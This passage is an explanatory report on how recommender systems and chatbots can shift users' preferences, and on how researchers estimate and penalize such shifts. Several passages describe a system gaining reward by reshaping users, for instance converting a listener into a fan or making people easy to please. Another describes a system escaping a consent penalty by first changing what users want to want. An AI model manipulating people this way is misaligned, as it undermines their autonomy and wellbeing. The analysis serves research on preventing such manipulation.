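# Estimating and penalizing preference shifts induced by AI systems

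## What a preference shift is and why training can cause one

A preference shift is a change in what a person wants. Wants change even without AI, through age, company, argument and boredom. The research described here covers shifts that an AI system causes by choosing what a person sees or by talking with them. Researchers try to predict these shifts before a system is released, and to limit the unwanted ones. Most of their work concerns recommender systems, the software that picks the posts, videos, songs and products on a screen. More recently, they have begun to study the same questions in chatbots.

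The usual starting point is *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley and MIT. They argued that whoever chooses a recommender also chooses, knowingly or not, how it will affect users' tastes and moods, and should estimate those effects before deployment. They wrote that, as of 2022, nobody had measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

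### The recommender loop

A recommender works in a loop. It shows the user a slate, which is a list of items, and the user picks one. The system records the pick, and hearing that song or reading that headline changes the user slightly. The system then builds the next slate from the longer record.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the system shows a slate sₜ at step t and the user makes a choice xₜ. A policy, the rule the system uses to choose its next action, maps the history of slates and choices to the next slate. The user also has an unobserved internal state zₜ, and the next state zₜ₊₁ depends on both zₜ and sₜ. The dependence on sₜ creates the problem, because each slate changes the user, whose choices then shape later slates.

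X is an example of how a large platform fills a slate. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of its public code. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. A model then predicts 15 probabilities for each post, such as the probability that the user will like it, reply to it or repost it. A weighted sum of those probabilities gives the base score, which further multipliers adjust. The code sets all 30 weights to zero by default, and X has not released the configuration that contains the real values. Outsiders can therefore see that X ranks by predicted engagement, but not which kinds of engagement count most. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) covers a newer release, from January 2026.

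Engagement means observed use, such as clicks or watch time, and platforms commonly treat it as a sign that the user got something of value. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those numbers represent attention they can sell to advertisers. In training, engagement usually serves as the reward, which is the number that the training procedure adjusts the policy to increase.

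A great deal turns on how far ahead that number reaches. If the designer trains a policy only for the reward of the next step, the result is a myopic policy. If the designer trains it for reward summed over many steps, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with the policy adjusted toward whatever earned more), the result is a long-horizon policy. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, offers a current example of a long-horizon goal. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write their ideal objective as

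J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here Rₜ is 1 if the user comes back within a set time after step t and 0 if not, and γ, a discount factor of at most 1, makes later returns count for less. E is an average over what the policy might show and how the user might respond over time. So a policy can raise J either by finding better images for the user as she is or by moving her into a state in which she returns more often, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

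Wang and colleagues reward substitutes for J at Pinterest, because returns are sparse and late, and reinforcement learning at that scale needs enormous amounts of interaction data. The substitutes, such as saves and long chains of related images, occur within the session and correlate with later returns. Pinterest now uses these rewards in its home feed, related images, search and notifications. Because an item gets credit for what the user does later in the session, the system still optimizes for more than the next click, without full reinforcement learning.

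### What "preference" means here

In this literature, a preference is a hidden state that explains momentary choices. Carroll and colleagues represent it as a list of numbers uₜ, one for each feature an item can have. They compute an item's value to the user by multiplying each of the user's numbers by the item's number for the same feature and adding the results. Their conference slides use two kinds of content, sensationalized news and dry journalism. If a reader's numbers go from 0.2 for sensationalized news and 0.8 for dry journalism to 0.7 and 0.3 a month later, the reader's preferences have shifted. An analyst can't observe these numbers directly and has to infer them from clicks using a choice model, which is an assumed formula that links preferences to the probability of each choice.

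This is a thin notion of preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reviews several others. Economists often use revealed preference, the ranking that a person's actions imply. Philosophers and some social scientists ask people directly for their stated preferences, which depend on honesty and on the wording of the question. Psychologists look at liking and disliking, and they distinguish desire, which has a single object, from preference, which compares alternatives. The paper itself adopts a very broad definition, under which a preference is any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking.

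*How Are Preferences Revealed?* distinguishes revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. It lists conditions under which the two tend to differ, including passive choice, limited personal experience and third-party marketing. A feed that autoplays videos between advertisements comes close to meeting all of them. Stated and revealed preferences also differ in practice. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm picked for them.

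Four other things can look like a preference in a click log:

- Belief concerns what the world is like, where preference concerns what one would like it to be. Someone who stops clicking on a restaurant because she heard it had closed has changed a belief.
- Mood passes. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns against reading a rating as one true degree of preference, since it also varies with the rater's current mood, the exact question and the time since the person consumed the item.
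- Habit can open an app with no wish behind it. The boundary is disputed here: Franklin and colleagues count habits and emotional reactions as part of preference.
- Lasting values lie deeper. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe four layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and the layers can pull in different directions.

Clicks mostly reflect short-term wants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden state fitted to momentary behavior is poorly suited to capturing long-term preferences. Anyone who reports a preference shift from clicks alone still has to rule out that a bad week or a piece of news caused the change in clicks.

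People may not have a finished preference for a system to find. Many psychologists hold that people partly construct their preferences as they choose. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, drew this conclusion from experiments in which people gave systematically different answers to logically equivalent questions. Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*, added that people overlook the passing circumstances behind a choice and attribute it to a stable taste, which then guides what they do next.

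The evidence that choosing changes preferences is mixed. In the classic experiment, people rate some objects, choose between two of them, and rate them again; the chosen object's rating rises and the rejected one's falls. Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that this pattern can appear even if nobody's tastes change, because the choice reveals preferences that the first rating missed. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, whose designs avoid this flaw, and still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, which is modest but clearly above zero. By contrast, *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) had people choose between lotteries for real money, and randomly set whether the first alternative to a given lottery was clearly better or clearly worse. People later picked the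 lotteries they had once chosen about as often as the ones they had once rejected.

These results are compatible. The lottery experiment removed any trade-off from the first choice, and a lottery's odds and payouts are fully specified. An unfamiliar song is much less well defined, so feeds probably resemble the psychologists' experiments more closely, though neither set of studies tested a feed. If choosing changes what people want, then every slate changes the user's preferences a little under any policy, so a designer cannot eliminate this influence and has to compare the changes under different policies.

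### Why engagement puts no price on change

Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could "completely overwrite a user's preferences" and still perform well by the standard metrics, as long as the user stayed engaged. This is because the reward at step t multiplies the chosen item by uₜ, the user's preferences at that step, and no term compares uₜ with u₀, her initial preferences.

An invented example shows what follows. A user of a music app clicks on 0.3 items a session. The system could instead turn her into a fan of one band. That takes three sessions of pushing music she does not yet care for, at 0.1 clicks each, and afterwards she clicks on 0.6 items a session. The running totals are:

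| Sessions | Leave her tastes alone | Turn her into a fan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The two courses produce the same total of expected clicks after five sessions, and conversion is ahead from the sixth. Over twenty sessions, conversion produces 10.5 expected clicks, compared with 6.0 without it. A myopic policy never starts conversion because doing so would lower the expected clicks in the first session from 0.3 to 0.1. Over an infinite horizon with discount factor γ, conversion produces the higher discounted total when γ exceeds about 0.74.

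She may be delighted with the band, but the table's totals would be the same if her new passion were a conspiracy channel, or if she had said beforehand that she dreaded becoming that sort of person. The totals also assume that the change lasts. Converting her loses 0.6 clicks up front and each session as a fan gains 0.3, so the fandom has to last more than two sessions to increase total clicks. It may not last that long. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) draws on psychological models in which people drift back to a baseline opinion, and on surveys in which users report choosing strategically what to consume. In the paper's account, some users deliberately skip recommendations to keep their tastes from changing.

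Carroll and colleagues suggest two reasons why one set of tastes might earn more than another in real life: a platform may stock more content for some tastes, and strong tastes may bring more engagement than lukewarm ones. Platforms do look for users whose activity increases. To find its substitute rewards, the Pinterest team took people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, and looked for behaviors that preceded a jump to three or more days a week over the next two weeks. Wang and colleagues report that about 4% made the jump. Those people may simply have found the site useful, but the measure would count them the same way if the site had changed what they wanted.

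### Incentive and by-product

Training can cause a shift in two ways, and they call for different remedies. In the music example, the shift earns reward, so long-horizon training creates an incentive for it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for such incentives. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would raise the score. It is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behavior however much training it had, revealed if a capable and well-trained learner would, and pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. In the music example, myopic training hides the incentive to create fans and long-horizon training reveals it, though a policy with too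 little data about fans may never pursue it.

A shift can also be a by-product that training doesn't reward. A myopic policy shows the user the item she is most likely to click. Choosing it makes her like that sort of item slightly more, so she becomes more likely to click on the next one. Her tastes narrow even though the policy was trained only to get the next click. Carroll and colleagues cite several earlier simulations in which myopic systems moved users in undesirable directions. In their own 2022 simulation, myopic systems had the same effect, but it was milder than with reinforcement learning.

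Both causes appear in a toy news site that Krueger and colleagues built. They programmed readers' interest in a topic to rise whenever the system put an article on that topic at the top, so interests drift under any recommender. They then added an outer layer of training, which ran 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Performance was still measured by prediction accuracy, but interests drifted faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the outer layer was associated with larger shifts only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive to shift interests. The experiment shows that a routine change in training can reveal such an incentive, but because the readers were simulated with a few lines of code, it does not show how often this happens on real sites.

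*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) also reports field evidence of an unplanned effect, from a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from what users did during the campaign and adjusted their feeds, and engagement remained different after the campaign ended. It is less clear whether the users' preferences changed. The system may have discovered tastes they already had, and the paper proposes using such campaigns to find latent preferences.

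Making a policy myopic, then, removes its incentive to shift preferences but does not rule out shifts that occur as a by-product. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that removing an incentive for a behavior does not prohibit the behavior, which may still occur incidentally. They often prefer removing the incentive to giving the system a positive incentive to keep people's preferences as they are, since such a system would also resist changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

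### The steps of the task

In their slides Carroll and colleagues put the work in the order of monitoring, quantifying and optimizing. Someone who has to limit preference shifts, or judge whether a company has limited them, needs a finer division:

1. Settle the criterion. Is becoming a fan an unwanted change, and who decides?
2. Estimate how preferences would move under the new policy, before anyone deploys it.
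3. Choose the baseline, the course of preferences to compare with. The listener might have discovered the band without help.
4. Measure the distance between the two courses. The difference between them is the induced shift.
5. Put a penalty or a constraint on that distance into training. In the music example, a charge of 0.3 clicks for every session she spends as a fan would make conversion a losing course at any horizon.
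6. Check whether the new objective still rewards influence by some other route.
7. Test the estimates on people, because everything up to this point rests on a model of the user.

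## Deciding which preference changes are unwanted

Measuring the size of a preference change isn't enough to tell whether it is unwanted, since the new fan in the music example has moved the same distance whether the change thrills or appalls her. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues avoided defining bad changes by choosing some "safe shifts" that they were willing to trust and measuring how far other shifts departed from them, though a designer still has to decide which shifts to trust.

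People have proposed judging a preference change by whether the earlier self would reject it, whether the later self regrets it, whether it goes against what the person wants to want, or whether the process bypassed her control. An invented user, Dana, makes these criteria easier to compare. In January she reads two political posts a week, mostly about her town. The ranking model predicts that she will reply more to political posts than to others, so it raises their share of her slates from 5% to 40%. By July she reads about national politics for an hour a day and has joined a campaign.

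### The earlier self

The simplest test is to describe the change to the person beforehand and see whether she objects. A designer could do this in a survey, or score the July outcome using the preferences the system inferred in January. If Dana would have said in January that she didn't want politics to fill her evenings, the change fails the test.

Asking people in advance whether they would accept a preference change is appealing because the new policy hasn't yet influenced their answers. But this test would also block a lot of learning. Many people who love opera once found it ridiculous and would have refused to let their taste be changed. A system that always deferred to the earlier self would cause reward lock-in, holding people to the preferences they had when the system learned them.

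The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a deeper difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as having a child, teach a person something she could not have learned any other way, and also change what she cares about. Beforehand she can't say how much she would value the outcome, because she doesn't know what it will be like. It is also unclear whether she should judge it by the values she has now or by the ones she would acquire. Paul suggests that a person can reasonably choose such an experience to discover who she will become.

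Designers therefore have reason to give more weight to an earlier self's objection when that self knows what the change would be like. Dana knows what it is like to lose an evening to her phone, but she may have no idea what it is like to care about a cause. Most of the changes that feeds cause are probably closer to the lost evening than to parenthood, so Paul's argument weakens this test but does not rule it out.

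### The later self

The opposite approach is to wait and ask the person whether she regrets the change. By then she knows what her new life is like and can answer a survey. In July, Dana is glad she changed and thinks her old self was badly informed.

People asked whether they regret a change in their preferences will judge it by their new preferences. If a system changes someone thoroughly enough, they won't object, so the test is most lenient when the influence is most complete. The test also comes too late to prevent the change, unless the designer can predict regret. And if a company trained a system to minimize reported regret, the system could succeed by making people less inclined to regret things.

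Philosophers and economists call a version of this problem adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People with few options may come to want only what they can get, so their contentment is poor evidence that the options were good. Kanwal and Tran bring this concern into AI alignment, citing feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and self-advocacy.

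A feed also controls people's options. If it stops showing long articles, a reader may stop wanting them and report that she is satisfied. A designer who relies on the later self should therefore restore the missing options before asking people what they prefer. The same literature also gives reason to doubt the earlier self's preferences, which may have adapted to narrow circumstances. A girl who has never met an engineer may not want to become one, and a system that protects her existing preferences will help prevent that from changing.

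Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposed a way to give both selves a say. A person facing a choice that will change her should use a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves value the outcomes. Some invented ratings out of 10 show how this works for Dana, with just two selves. January's Dana rates the political life at 2 and her old life at 6. July's Dana rates the political life at 9. Had the feed left her alone, she would still rate her old life at 6 in July. If the later self has weight w, the two courses score:

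- Become political: 2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w
- Stay as she was: 6(1 − w) + 6w = 6

The change comes out ahead when w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Data about Dana's clicks can't determine w. Pettigrew was also writing about people who choose for themselves, and it is much less obvious that a company may pick the weights for its users. The average also gives a system trained on this score an incentive to make people easy to please. If the feed could make July's Dana rate her new life at 10, the change would come out ahead at any weight above 0.5.

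### What the person wants to want

People often have views about their own preferences, and these offer another standard. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argued that no solution to the problem can work without them. A meta-preference is a preference about a preference, such as wishing one did not enjoy gossip. Crossing preferences with meta-preferences gives four cases, with an example added to each here:

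| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having that preference** | Righteous pleasure: enjoys vegetables and is glad to | Righteous hatred: loathes cigarettes and is glad to |
| **Dislikes having that preference** | Guilty pleasure: enjoys a trashy film and wishes she didn't | Guilty hatred: can't stand exercise and wishes she could |

Clicks can help an analyst tell what a viewer wants to watch, but not whether the viewer approves of wanting it, because someone who feels guilty about watching and someone who feels righteous about it both press play. Ashton and Franklin also write that "causal analysis alone won't cut it." A recommender may have caused a welcome shift just as much as an unwelcome one, so tracing the cause of a shift doesn't show whether it was unwanted.

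They distinguish a further kind of meta-preference, the conative preference, which concerns what a person would like to prefer in the future, because someone with a guilty pleasure does not necessarily want to lose it. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so that he doesn't miss out on the cooking. A recommender can wrong such a person by changing his preferences in ways he doesn't want, or by keeping them as they are. The second matters as much to a designer as the first, because a system that learned to hide every mushroom recipe would accurately reflect his current tastes but would not help him come to like mushrooms.

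Meta-preferences are a better standard than momentary wants because they change more slowly. Seeing a fast-food restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch, but not her wish to be healthy. Meta-preferences can still change, and Ashton and Franklin give chronic illness as an example of an experience that may change them. They also vary in strength, and Franklin and colleagues caution in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

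A worse problem is that meta-preferences can be adaptive too. A teenager in a hostile home may wish he weren't gay, and few people would want a recommender to help him change. So a person's disapproval of her own preference is evidence, but not proof, that a change toward it is unwanted.

### Asking first

People also care how their preferences change. Someone might be happy that a friend talked her into running, but angry to learn that an advertiser had arranged for the friend to do it. Ashton and Franklin call these views preference-change preferences. They say people generally welcome self-development, a change that someone starts voluntarily by seeking knowledge or experience. In their account, manipulation occurs when an outside party deliberately changes a person's preferences without permission. They hold that it need not be secret, since a person can know exactly how a technique works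 and still succumb to it.

Others focus mainly on whether the influence is hidden. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argued in 2011 that covert influence interferes with autonomy because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they can't correctly understand. On that view, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

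Ashton and Franklin make the practical proposal that systems get users' consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could ask her before showing it. Film classification already does something similar by warning viewers about a film's contents early enough for them to stay away, though it doesn't tell them how the film will affect them. A system could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals and the user says this is wrong, it can treat those viewings as an anomaly.

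The proposal depends on a good prediction and on asking about a whole series of slates at once. One slate hardly changes anybody, so asking about each would be tiresome and misleading. The company might instead tell Dana in January that, at the current rate, she will probably be reading about politics for an hour a day by summer, and ask whether she wants that. Paul's difficulty applies here too, because Dana can give more informed consent to the hour of reading than to becoming a campaigner.

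Ashton and Franklin admit that consent would not end manipulation, because the recommender could influence users' meta-preferences instead. Suppose a company penalizes its system for every shift that Dana doesn't endorse. The system can avoid the penalty by leaving her preferences alone. It can also avoid it by first showing her stories that make political obsession look admirable, waiting until she wants to be that sort of person, and then showing her political content with her full approval. Ashton and Franklin leave open how easy it would be to change meta-preferences this way. Relying on preferences about meta-preferences doesn't obviously help, since a system might influence those as well, and the same is true of the unlimited further levels they allow.

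### How the change came about

If every preference is open to influence, one response is to judge the process of change rather than the result. Nora Ammann does this in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays whose argument also appears in a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She borrows the idea of legitimacy from political philosophy. Just as an election can be legitimate whoever wins, a change of values can be legitimate whatever the new values are. On her account, legitimacy depends on how far the person directs the process and how far they can slow, stop or redirect it.

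Her main examples are three people who come to love jazz.

- Daniel is so bored at a concert that he falls asleep, but he suspects that his jazz-loving friend has found something he is missing. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually he hears it. He could have given up at any point.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. It uses coercive persuasion and psychoactive substances to make its members love the music. She may have chosen the first meetings freely, but the methods wear down her ability to choose the later ones.
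- Finley has no particular view of jazz. A recommender serves up a lot of videos about it, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books on the subject.

Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, even though both end up with the same harmless taste. Finley's case is hard because the two parts of the standard lead to different conclusions. Finley did not set out to appreciate jazz, and the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden a user's horizons did. Feeds can also encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back. But nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app on any evening. Ammann concludes that the case has elements of both legitimate and illegitimate change, and she presents self-determination as a starting point, not a complete theory.

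Daniel's example draws on Agnes Callard's work on aspiration, the process of trying to acquire a value that one doesn't yet fully grasp. Callard argues that aspiration can be rational. Daniel can't yet appreciate jazz for the reasons his friend does, but he has what she calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of the value he hopes to acquire. Unlike Paul's account, Callard's gives designers a sign to look for before the change. A user who searches for "jazz for beginners", or who keeps returning to music she rates poorly, may be aspiring, in which case a system that filtered out the low-rated music would thwart her.

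This is one way that preventing change can do harm. Ammann gives that harm as much weight as the harm of causing illegitimate change, writing that AI systems should "neither cause value change illegitimately, nor forestall legitimate cases". She first defends legitimate change on grounds of freedom, arguing that a society that arbitrarily stopped people from developing new values would be authoritarian even if it satisfied all their existing ones. She also adapts an argument from John Stuart Mill that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to find out.

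She attributes this to value collapse, an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Values guide attention, and an explicit measure of a value narrows that attention. Students who chase a grade average may stop noticing curiosity or wisdom, which the average doesn't capture, and so miss the experiences that would have shown them what it leaves out. An AI assistant that picks hobbies to fit a man's recorded tastes could narrow his attention in the same way. A penalty on all preference change would push a recommender toward matching recorded tastes.

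A purely procedural test ignores where people end up. A gambling habit can pass if an adult develops it with full information and a working "stop" button. The test can also rule out changes that people have good reason to want, such as those from a residential treatment program that someone enters because she will find it hard to leave. Still, a designer can apply the test without deciding whether jazz or politics is good for anyone. She can check whether the user looked for the material before the system pushed it, whether the user could tell that her feed was changing, and whether pressing "show less" changed the slates, and how quickly.

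### The European Union's ban

European law uses something close to the procedural test, with a harm requirement on top. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four conditions hold together. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set them out:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
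2. The system uses one of those techniques.
3. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting behavior. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques from training data or by gaming human feedback. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, which makes it closer to Ashton and Franklin's view of manipulation than to one that requires secrecy.

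Consent also matters. For example, the Commission does not regard a language-learning system as manipulative if it uses subliminal techniques openly and with its users' free and informed consent. It also treats personalized recommendations as lawful persuasion when they rest on transparent algorithms and on users' preferences and controls. An opaque feed isn't automatically banned, though, because the ban's other conditions must also be met.

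Unlike Ammann's account, the law has a harm requirement. In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover it because significant harm is unlikely. The chatbot would fail Ammann's test because the steering is hidden, though a smoker who wishes she didn't enjoy cigarettes might approve of it. The law also concerns distorted behavior and decisions. A feed could change what millions of people enjoy without breaking the law, as long as nobody came to significant harm.

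The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The February 2025 guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. Sources differ on when enforcement could begin. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025, and adds that authorities had announced no action a year after the ban took effect. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 for the enforcement rules.

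That report also considered calls to address addictive design and dark patterns, which are interfaces that trick or pressure users. The Commission judged that the existing bans already cover the most harmful instances, but promised to keep monitoring the issue. A July 2026 amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The new bans concern sexual and intimate imagery, not preference change. A separate proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, may go further on manipulative design. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported in November that the draft would ban ten practices, including fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. A ranking policy like the one behind Dana's feed uses neither of these interface tricks.

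### One user, six verdicts

A few more facts about Dana make the disagreements clearer. In July she is glad that she cares about politics, but wishes she didn't enjoy the angry posts so much. She likes picking up interests from friends and dislikes the idea of a company choosing them for her. She never searched for politics before the feed began to promote it. The feed had a working "show less" button, but the change was too gradual for her to notice. She has lost some sleep but nothing else.

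| Test | What counts in Dana's case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | In January she didn't want politics to fill her evenings | Unwanted |
| Later self | In July she is glad of the change | Acceptable |
| Meta-preferences | She endorses the interest but not the taste for anger | Split |
| Preference-change preferences | She objects to a company choosing her interests | Unwanted |
| Self-direction and power to stop | She didn't start it; she could have stopped it, had she noticed | Unclear |
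| EU ban | No prohibited technique and no significant harm | Outside the ban |

The verdicts imply different fixes. To satisfy Dana's earlier self, the company would keep political posts near 5%, and she would probably never join the campaign she now values. To satisfy her meta-preferences, it would show fewer angry posts and leave the rest of the politics alone. To meet Ammann's test, it would notify her in March, when the share has reached perhaps 15%, and give her an easy way to lower it. If Dana read the notice and carried on, the process would look much more legitimate, but her January self would object as strongly as before.

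One could combine several standards. Kanwal and Tran propose formal constraints to keep changes in a person's values coherent, well informed, reflectively endorsed by that person, and within limits on manipulation. Carroll and others' 2024 standard of unambiguous desirability is similarly demanding because it requires a person's different selves to agree. Dana's selves disagree, so a strict rule of this kind would prohibit what happened to her, including the part she is proudest of.

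Timing also matters, because a system can influence what Dana will think in July about her life, her feed and the sort of person she wants to be, but not what she answered in January. Before the new policy starts, a cautious company would therefore record her meta-preferences and her views on being changed, then ask again afterwards. It would use the later answers to check the system and keep them out of the reward.

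## Estimating how a new policy would change preferences

The company could survey Dana in January and again in July to learn how her preferences changed under a policy it had already run on her. But to decide whether to launch a new policy, it has to predict how that policy would change users' preferences. Its click records don't show this, because they cover only the slates shown under earlier policies and what users did with them.

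One way to predict how a policy would change preferences is to simulate people using assumed rules for how they change. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) assumes that people's preferences move toward items they enjoy and away from items they dislike. Other rules are just as plausible. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) drew candidates from psychology and criticized some recent models for making implausible predictions. People often come to like what they see repeatedly, but they also get used to pleasures and enjoy them less. If someone hears a song every day, a simulation that includes only the first effect would predict that they come to like it more, while one that includes only the second would predict that they get bored of it.

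In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed using logs to learn how slates change preferences, instead of assuming it as all the earlier work on preference shifts that they knew of had done. Their method still assumes how preferences produce clicks.

### From clicks to a belief about preferences

A user's preferences are part of her hidden state, so the analyst can only hold a belief about them, which here means a probability for each possible set of preferences. As their choice model, Carroll and colleagues use a standard formula from economics, the conditional logit:

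P(x | s, u) ∝ s(x) · exp(β x·u)

Here s(x) is the share of the slate taken up by items of type x, x·u is the value of such an item to a user with preferences u, and β measures how consistently she picks what she values. She picks at random from the slate if β is 0 and nearly always picks her favorite if β is large. The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its sum over all types of item to make the probabilities add up to 1.

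Take an invented news reader who is either a sensational type or a dry type. Each type assigns a value of 1 to its own kind of news and 0 to the other kind. With β at 1 and a slate split evenly between the two kinds, the sensational type clicks on a sensational story with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.731, and the dry type does so with probability 0.269. Before any clicks, the analyst considers the two types equally likely. After one sensational click, the probability that she is the sensational type is

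(0.5 × 0.731) / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269) = 0.73

A second sensational click raises it to 0.88, if nothing changes in between.

Suppose that each slate turns 20% of dry readers into sensational ones and changes no one else. After the first click and the first slate's effect, the estimated probability that she is a sensational reader is 0.78 instead of 0.73, because the slate may have just converted her. The second click raises it to 0.91. The analyst can also estimate what she was like at the start, and the possibility of conversion lowers the probability that she was already a sensational reader then.

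| Probability of the sensational type, after two sensational clicks | If preferences stay fixed | If each slate converts 20% of dry readers |
|---|---|---|
| When she saw the first slate | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| When she saw the second slate | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The 20% is the preference dynamics in this example. In practice the analyst doesn't know it, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to take its place. The network reads a user's slates and choices up to step t and outputs a belief about her preferences at step t + 1. The choice model then turns this belief, together with the next slate, into a probability for each possible click:

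P(xₜ₊₁) = the sum, over every possible u, of belief(u) × P(xₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, u)

Training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the clicks users made, so nobody has to label preferences. In this example, a sensational click is followed by another 61% of the time if slates convert nobody, and 63% of the time if they convert 20% of dry readers. A network that outputs the right belief will therefore predict the second click slightly better than one that ignores conversion. But the analyst would need about 1,500 such pairs of clicks for the gap to reach two standard errors, even though this example has only two types of reader and one unknown number.

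### Simulating a policy that nobody has deployed

Once the network can predict the next step, Carroll and colleagues chain the predictions together. Their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Take a user's logged slates and choices up to today, or an empty history for a newcomer.
2. Use the network to compute a belief about her next preferences.
3. Let the new policy pick a slate, given the history so far.
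4. Work out the probability of each choice from the belief and the choice model, and draw one choice at random.
5. Add the slate and the simulated choice to the history as if they had really happened, and return to step 2 until the simulation reaches the date of interest.
6. Repeat the whole run many times and average the beliefs at each date.

Simulating users' choices matters because a personalized policy reacts to them. If a simulated reader clicks on a sensational story, the new policy may show her more such stories, which changes her preferences further. In another run, a different first click may shift her preferences in the opposite direction.

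Suppose the news site considers a policy whose slates are 80% sensational, and the network has learned that each such slate converts 30% of the remaining dry readers. If half the readers are sensational at the start, Algorithm 1 predicts 65% after one slate, about 76% after two and 83% after three. The site could compare this forecast with one for its current policy before showing anyone the new slates.

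### Users whom earlier policies have already changed

A forecast that starts from a user's current preferences can make a harmful policy look harmless. By July, Dana is reading about politics for an hour a day. If the company now considers another policy that fills her feed with politics, Algorithm 1 may predict that her preferences will hardly change, because the old policy has already caused most of the shift. To judge the new policy, the company needs to know how Dana's preferences would have changed if it had used that policy since January.

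Carroll and colleagues call this counterfactual estimation, and their Algorithm 2 does it in two stages. First, a network estimates the user's initial preferences from what she did later. They train it to predict each user's first choice from the rest of her history. They then use Bayes' rule to add the information from the first choice. In the news example, this stage produces the 0.85 in the table, whereas Algorithm 1 would have started from 0.91.

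The second stage simulates the user's time on the platform under the new policy. Another network takes the belief about her initial preferences as an extra input. Because the logs never contain the same person under two policies, Carroll and colleagues train this network to reconstruct what users did under the old policy, given their estimated initial preferences. They then run Algorithm 1 from an empty history, with the new policy choosing the slates. The penalty they use in training relies on the same method to compare a user's preferences with those she would have had under a policy the designer trusts, such as one that shows random slates.

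The first stage recovers only a user's initial preferences, not the rest of her hidden state, such as what she expected the feed to show. "Initial" here means at the first step in the log. If the records begin three years after Dana joined, the estimate of her initial preferences will include three years of influence that the replay can't remove.

### The 2022 simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up and compare with the estimates. The estimator itself used only slates and choices, as it would on a real platform.

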